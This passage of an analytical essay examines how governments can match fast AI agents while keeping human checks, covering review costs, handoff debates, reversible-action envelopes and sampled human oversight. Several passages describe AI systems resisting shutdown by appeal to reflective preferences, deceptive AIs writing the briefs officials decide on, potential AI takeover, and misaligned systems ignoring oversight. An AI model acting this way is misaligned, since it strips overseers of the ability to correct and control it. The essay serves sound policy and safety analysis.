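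Suppose a response works only if the threat has grown less than tenfold by the time the cycle ends. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, so cutting the cycle from 500 days to 284 changes the outcome only if the threat doubles every 86 to 150 days. If it grows more slowly, both cycles finish in time, and if it grows faster, neither does. This range is narrow, but nobody can choose how fast a threat will grow, so a partial gain is worth having.

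An opponent that reacts is harder to deal with. If the agents can make one move a day, they make 500 moves during the old cycle and 284 during the new one, and in either case they will have found a way around the rule by the time it takes effect. To limit them to ten moves, the institution would have to decide in ten days.

A reader of Christiano's essay on strategy-stealing made a similar point with a duel between two equally quick cowboys. One plans to copy whatever the other does, and loses because the other's strategy is to shoot first. The reply was that the strategy-stealing assumption only requires an equally good strategy to exist, and the copier could have shot first too. For a slow institution, this means that preparing in advance works better than reacting. A ministry can use AI to draft its emergency orders in a quiet year and get them through parliament then.

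Slowness also matters less to the stronger side. Christiano points out that a large majority does not have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority. People who hold 99% of the world's resources can waste many moves without losing, as long as they know the agents exist and no single move is decisive.

The agents may not be so unified either. An old idea was that AI systems would cooperate easily by reading each other's source code, but developers train current models instead of writing them line by line, and a model cannot read its own weights. Copies of one model are the most likely to share aims without bargaining.

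### The delay that AI support leaves

With aligned AI as capable as the agents, an institution matches them on analysis and planning, which take 24 of the 284 days. The other 260 days go to steps that the agents skip because no agent needs persuading.

AI support removes much of the delay, but mostly the part caused by a lack of staff. The remaining gap between institutions and unified agents comes almost entirely from the need for consent.

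AI could shorten some bargaining by making promises easier to believe. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States and China might trust suitably trained AIs to keep an agreement that neither trusts the other's politicians to keep. That would remove a cause of delay that better briefing cannot address, but it would require both governments to put AI systems in a position to betray them.

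### What human steps cost once AI is fast

A human organisation may also use the same AI and drop its human steps. Before AI, a rival government that skipped consultation, clearance, review and signature would have needed 240 days for the illustrative rule, about half the 500 days needed by a government that kept them. If AI makes the remaining work ten times faster, the rival needs 24 days against 284, so it is almost twelve times as fast. The human steps take 260 days in both cases, but AI increases the relative advantage of dropping them.

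*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes this pressure in AI research. Once AI does most of the work, the remaining human steps become bottlenecks, and by Amdahl's law each further step handed to AI speeds up the process more than the last. Suppose a process has ten human steps of one day each and the AI's work takes almost no time. Handing the first step to AI makes the process about 1.1 times as fast, while handing over the ninth, when only two are left, doubles its speed.

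This growing reward applies to races in which relative speed matters. When a threat is just growing, saving a day shrinks it by the same factor whether the day comes from removing the first human step or the last. A government that faces a spreading problem, and not an opponent who reacts, therefore has less reason to give up its final human check than Amdahl's law seems to suggest.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. Teams that give up much of their own judgment might win because they are more efficient, and important work would then drift away from human values. This is a prediction, and the twelvefold figure shows only that the incentive exists. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a related idea, that AI-accelerated decisions feed a loop in which faster decisions lead to still faster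 ones.

AI can also speed up the threat. If the rogue group's doubling time falls below 57 days, the 284-day institution faces a threat more than 32 times its starting size, which is worse than what the 500-day institution faced with a doubling time of 100 days. If governments could instead stretch the doubling time from 100 days to 200, even the 500-day institution would face a threat only 5.7 times its starting size. That is less than the 7 times it would face if AI made drafting ten times faster but the threat still doubled every 100 days.

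### How long the human check can be

The proposal's central dilemma is that a shorter human check speeds up the institution but gives people less of a role in the decision. The table illustrates this with an invented rule that each hour of checking finds half of the remaining errors.

| Time per decision | Share of errors caught | Decisions one person can check in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11% | 240 |
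| 1 hour | 50% | 40 |
| 4 hours | 94% | 10 |

For a single decision, adding four hours of careful checking to a 284-day cycle makes no practical difference, so an institution that skimps on the check loses most of its protection and saves almost no time. Several people can also check separate decisions at the same time.

The dilemma is severe when each decision depends on the one before. Suppose an AI needs an hour to prepare each of twenty moves and cannot plan the next until it sees how the last turned out. The twenty moves take 20 hours with no human check and 100 hours with a four-hour check on each, and extra reviewers do not help. A contest with agents that react to each move could well look like this.

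Cutting each check to ten minutes would bring the series down to about 23 hours, but the reviewers would soon approve by habit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive requests too often may stop engaging with them, and suggests deliberately adding some friction. It also warns against putting experts into a process merely to take the blame when something goes wrong. Both warnings are reasons to ask people rarely and give them time to answer.

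Human review can also become less effective even when reviewers spend just as long on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. The advice itself causes this change, so a test at launch can show that no single answer does much harm and still miss the problem. A ministry would therefore have to measure its reviewers' error rate repeatedly.

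*Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that human control requires authority inside the organisation, independent oversight from outside, and enough time to use either while it can still change the outcome. The time requirement is easy to check. An official who has four hours to review an action that takes full effect in one hour does not have control, whatever their authority on paper.

### Strategies that nobody in the room understands

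Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, raised a different objection to Christiano's assumption. An aligned AI that respects its users' short-term preferences also respects their mistakes, including their failure to understand a complicated strategy. A rogue AI does not have this limit, so people who reject every plan they do not understand cannot match some of its best strategies, however fast they decide.

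Christiano replied that Dai was reading short-term preferences too narrowly. He meant something closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". An AI given that instruction can use methods its owner has never heard of. He also meant the preferences people would have after reflection, which the AI has to work out.

That answer makes the AI more competitive, but Dai then asked what happens if a user tries to switch the AI off and it concludes that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that the user's wish to stay in control must also be interpreted as what they would want on reflection. Whether the off switch works then depends on the AI understanding that wish correctly.

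Dai and others in the discussion eventually distinguished plans that people can understand from plans they can only evaluate. In the antibiotic shortage, the AI might propose 300 small purchases in 40 countries, timed so that the price does not jump. The minister cannot follow the reasoning behind each purchase, but can cap the total cost, have lawyers check the contracts, ask another company's AI to look for flaws, and try 10 purchases before approving the rest.

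An institution that accepts only plans it understands leaves more of the choice to humans but gives up some strength. It could also accept plans that it can evaluate without fully understanding, but then its choice is only as good as the evaluation. Evaluation works for the ten trial purchases because their resale price is known within days. A plan for deterring a hostile group of AI agents might give no feedback until it failed.

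### Too early or too late

The AI Futures Project expects most powerful people in charge of AI programmes to let AI systems run their own data centres and improve themselves while the risk of betrayal is still high, yet to insist on human approval of decisions long after it has begun to mostly cause delay. This could lead to an awkward period in which AIs are able to take over if they try, while problems they could have solved quickly remain unsolved. The project is not confident in this forecast and accepts that such a period might make sense.

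AI-drafted options fit this description closely, because the minister has to trust the estimates but still makes the decision. Whether leaving the decision with the minister is worth the delay depends on what the AI is like.

| The AI is | What the minister's choice adds |
|---|---|
| Honest, and shares the minister's aims | Mostly delay |
| Honest, but sometimes mistaken | Protection against mistakes the minister can spot |
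| Honest, but more willing to take risks than the minister | A say over where policy is heading |
| Deceptive and very capable | Little, because it also writes the brief |

The two middle rows will probably be the most common cases for some time, and they are the best reason for the minister to keep the decision. The last row is the case people fear from misaligned AI, and the minister's choice is a weak defence against it. Institutions need separate evidence that the drafting AI is trustworthy before they rely on it.

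Some people would hand over the decisions too. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions and fast enough for a period of rapid change. The essay says that before any handoff there should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and that they should have stable preferences, stay open to moral argument and have a good record on lower-stakes work such as running a company. It also calls for an earlier period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI, so on this view AI-drafted options are a trial stage before handoff.

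Bentham's Bulldog compares handoff to representative democracy, in which voters let others decide. But voters can remove a representative at the next election. One of the essay's preferred routes to handoff is to give political rights to digital minds. They could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions, and humans could not vote to reverse that. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping humans in charge might disenfranchise far more beings, that humans could keep control of the resources nearest to them, and that on some moral views only the quality of decisions matters. Readers who reject those views have much less reason to accept the conclusion.

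The speed argument also conflicts with the essay's conditions for handoff, because it takes time to establish that an AI does not scheme and to watch it run a company. A crisis fast enough to require handoff may not leave enough time to show that handoff is safe.

Others expect that AIs in charge would slow progress down. If the AIs shared human values, they would worry that rapid progress could cause extinction, and they might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown. Given the doubling figures above, that could help more than any increase in decision speed. People who hold this view also think the AIs might later hand decisions back, so governments should not dismantle their institutions in the meantime. But keeping the buildings and statutes would not be enough if officials had lost the skill to make the decisions.

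### Losing influence without losing a contest

An institution could also keep pace with every rival and still stop serving the people it governs. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work in government and serve in the army, and because officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Once AI does this work, a government loses some of its reasons to listen to its citizens. They compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their taxpayers.

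Competition drives this shift from people to AI, even if no AI seeks power. A government that keeps people in its offices falls behind one that replaces them with AI. Politicians still vote, but increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning each AI with its owner's intentions would not be enough to prevent people from losing influence.

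*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies this to deliberation, arguing that institutions that see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will sensibly cut it. People then lose the ability to judge, which makes it harder for them to contest the next cut. The argument is plausible, but it concerns a possible future around 2049 and is not a finding about any government.

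*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume people never challenge the AI systems. People sometimes do. Poland's job centres had to give up their profiling software after a court ruled against the law behind it, and Californians may soon vote on an amendment about AI in lawmaking. But unemployed people in Poland knew the software had categorised them. A patient whose town drops out of a ministry's short list would probably never learn that the option had existed, and so would have nothing obvious to challenge.

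One critic of Kulveit and colleagues compared humans to the aristocrats who lost relative power during the industrial revolution without necessarily becoming poorer. The critic argued that legal protection could likewise keep people comfortable among more powerful AIs. The main reply was to ask why AIs that far surpassed humans would keep honouring human law. The aristocrats also still had a vote and could sell their land to people who needed it.

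### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this view but cited public remarks by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, for example, Amodei had said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over". He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decided worse than AI.

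Rival executives had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to the old dispute about autocracy. A ruler with total power might decide faster, but speed would not justify giving up self-determination. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes.

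Amodei also distinguished between AI governing and AI completing tasks. Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought some deployments might have to slow or stop to protect jobs, and AI that builds the next AI too autonomously might need limits.

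*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei then accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued on 5 December that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit.

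Every company in the dispute sells systems that automate decisions, and each has a commercial reason to sound reassuring. Their stated positions are close. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, and Castro notes that the divide may be narrower in practice than the rhetoric suggests.

The dispute is less useful for judging AI-drafted options, because they involve both sides of Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task. Drafting an import order is a task, while choosing to issue it is governing. Ranking four options depends on how much weight each consideration gets, which is about as political as anything a ministry decides, even though the ranking looks like a task.

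Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was more concerned that people might not choose at all. He told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will come to direct governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), he said people hold this belief because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He urged the audience to reject it, and in November published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), which he described as his own view and not OpenAI's. If he is right about the industry, the belief could be self-fulfilling, since few companies would spend time designing a human check they expect to disappear.

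### Acting first when a step can be undone

Several arrangements try to escape the dilemma by using human time only where it does the most good. One sorts decisions by whether people can reverse them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) develops this approach for computer security, where an organisation may have to isolate a hacked machine faster than anyone can approve it. A named person sets an "action envelope" in advance, which lists the kinds of action the AI may take alone and the limits on each. The organisation must be able to undo these actions within a time it can tolerate. The AI acts immediately inside the envelope, and people audit its actions later. It needs prior approval for anything else, even when the action is urgent.

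The same rule would suit parts of the response to the antibiotic shortage. The AI could move stock between hospitals overnight and place orders that the ministry can cancel, but it would not be allowed to decide which patients go untreated.

Acting first is worthwhile when the expected harm from wrong steps is smaller than the expected harm from waiting. Let e be the chance that a step is wrong, H the harm a wrong step does before somebody undoes it, and D the harm from delaying a right one. The AI should act first if

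e × H < (1 − e) × D

Suppose 5% of the AI's proposed stock transfers are wrong. Making a wrong transfer delays treatment by 20 patient-days before the morning review, while waiting for approval delays treatment by 3 patient-days for each correct transfer. The expected harm per proposed transfer is 1 patient-day if the AI acts immediately and 2.85 if it waits, so it should act. If a wrong transfer did ten times as much harm, the expected harm from acting would be 10 patient-days, and the AI should wait.

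A step becomes harder to undo once it has happened. By the time a reviewer examines last night's transfer, the new arrangement is the status quo, and in the setter model a change in the fall-back changes what people will accept. Many small reversible transfers can also add up to something permanent, such as a rural ward that closes because its staff have left. Both problems are smaller if each action expires after a few days unless a person renews it, and if somebody reviews the month's actions together.

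The limits need not stay fixed either. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a project in which one AI incident makes others more likely, and compares full delegation with AI-assisted human decisions. Delegation costs less to run, but human involvement can stop a cascade, so the best policy changes with the number of recent incidents. A ministry using this approach would give the AI wide limits in calm weeks and narrow ones after two bad transfers. It would still need reliable incident records and measurements of how much supervision helps. It would also have to slow down as incidents accumulate, which is often when a government most wants to move quickly. An opponent that knew this could cause small incidents to slow it down.

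### Deliberating on aims and delegating the detail

People could also focus on setting aims, limits and weights, and leave the detail to AI. Governments already do something similar with human staff, as when Congress passes an act and leaves an agency to write the rules under it.

An institution can deliberate before it has to act quickly. A health ministry could spend a month in a quiet year asking doctors, hospital managers and patients how to weigh travel distance against deaths, and publish the answer. In the next shortage, the AI would apply those weights on the first evening. The delay would be short even against a fast opponent, because people would already have made most of the choices.

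People often find out what they want only when they see the details, such as a choice between a tax credit and a grant. A month of talk about principles might never raise such a question. The AI would have to recognise when the stated aims left an important choice open, then stop and ask. Opponents could also learn from published limits what the AI will not do. If it may spend up to a million dollars without approval, hostile agents can look for an attack that costs more than that to stop.

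### Asking only sometimes

Paul Christiano has proposed an arrangement that he calls a human in the counterfactual loop. Whenever an AI system reaches a decision that needs human judgment, it randomly selects whether to consult a person. In a small share of cases it does, and the person gets the full context and as long as necessary to answer. In all other cases, the AI predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. The AI cannot tell beforehand which cases will go to a person, so it has to make an honest prediction every time.

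Having an AI imitate human judgment, with people reviewing only a few cases, removes nearly all of the delay. It also improves the judgment being imitated, because reviewers can spend days on each case. Christiano notes that a committee could do the reviewing, or, as an extreme example, a whole democracy. The AI would then act in seconds on its best guess about what a citizens' assembly would conclude after a month.

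Suppose a ministry's AI makes 200 consequential decisions a day. Reviewing every decision for four hours would take people 800 hours a day. If each decision instead has a 1% chance of being selected for review, people review two a day on average, which takes one person a working day. Over 250 working days, that gives about 500 careful reviews, enough to tell whether the AI's predictions match human judgment 97% of the time or only 90%. Christiano's illustrative figure is 0.001%, at which this ministry would review about one decision every 500 days. He thinks systems would need enough contact with people to keep the reviewers in practice and to give the AI examples to learn from.

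Selecting decisions at random with a 1% chance would also miss about 99 out of 100 of the most important ones. The ministry could fix this by raising the chance of selection as the stakes rise, and by selecting every decision it could not undo.

Christiano also describes a test of whether a predictor is good enough. The test is to record the circumstances of a real decision, let people deliberate over it at length afterwards, and see whether the AI's prediction or the hurried official's choice came closer to their conclusion. If the AI does better, the case for asking the hurried official becomes much weaker. A government could run this test now on old decisions, without giving any AI the power to act.

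The arrangement has limits that better prediction would not remove. An AI can predict what people would say only from what it knows. If it does not know about the boxes of antibiotic in the ward cupboards, its prediction of the pharmacist's answer will not mention them. The people whose answers it predicts have not agreed to anything, so a hospital that lost its supply could fairly say that nobody had decided this. As Christiano acknowledges, every form of oversight depends on the AI going along with it, and a misaligned system could ignore the prediction or the coin.
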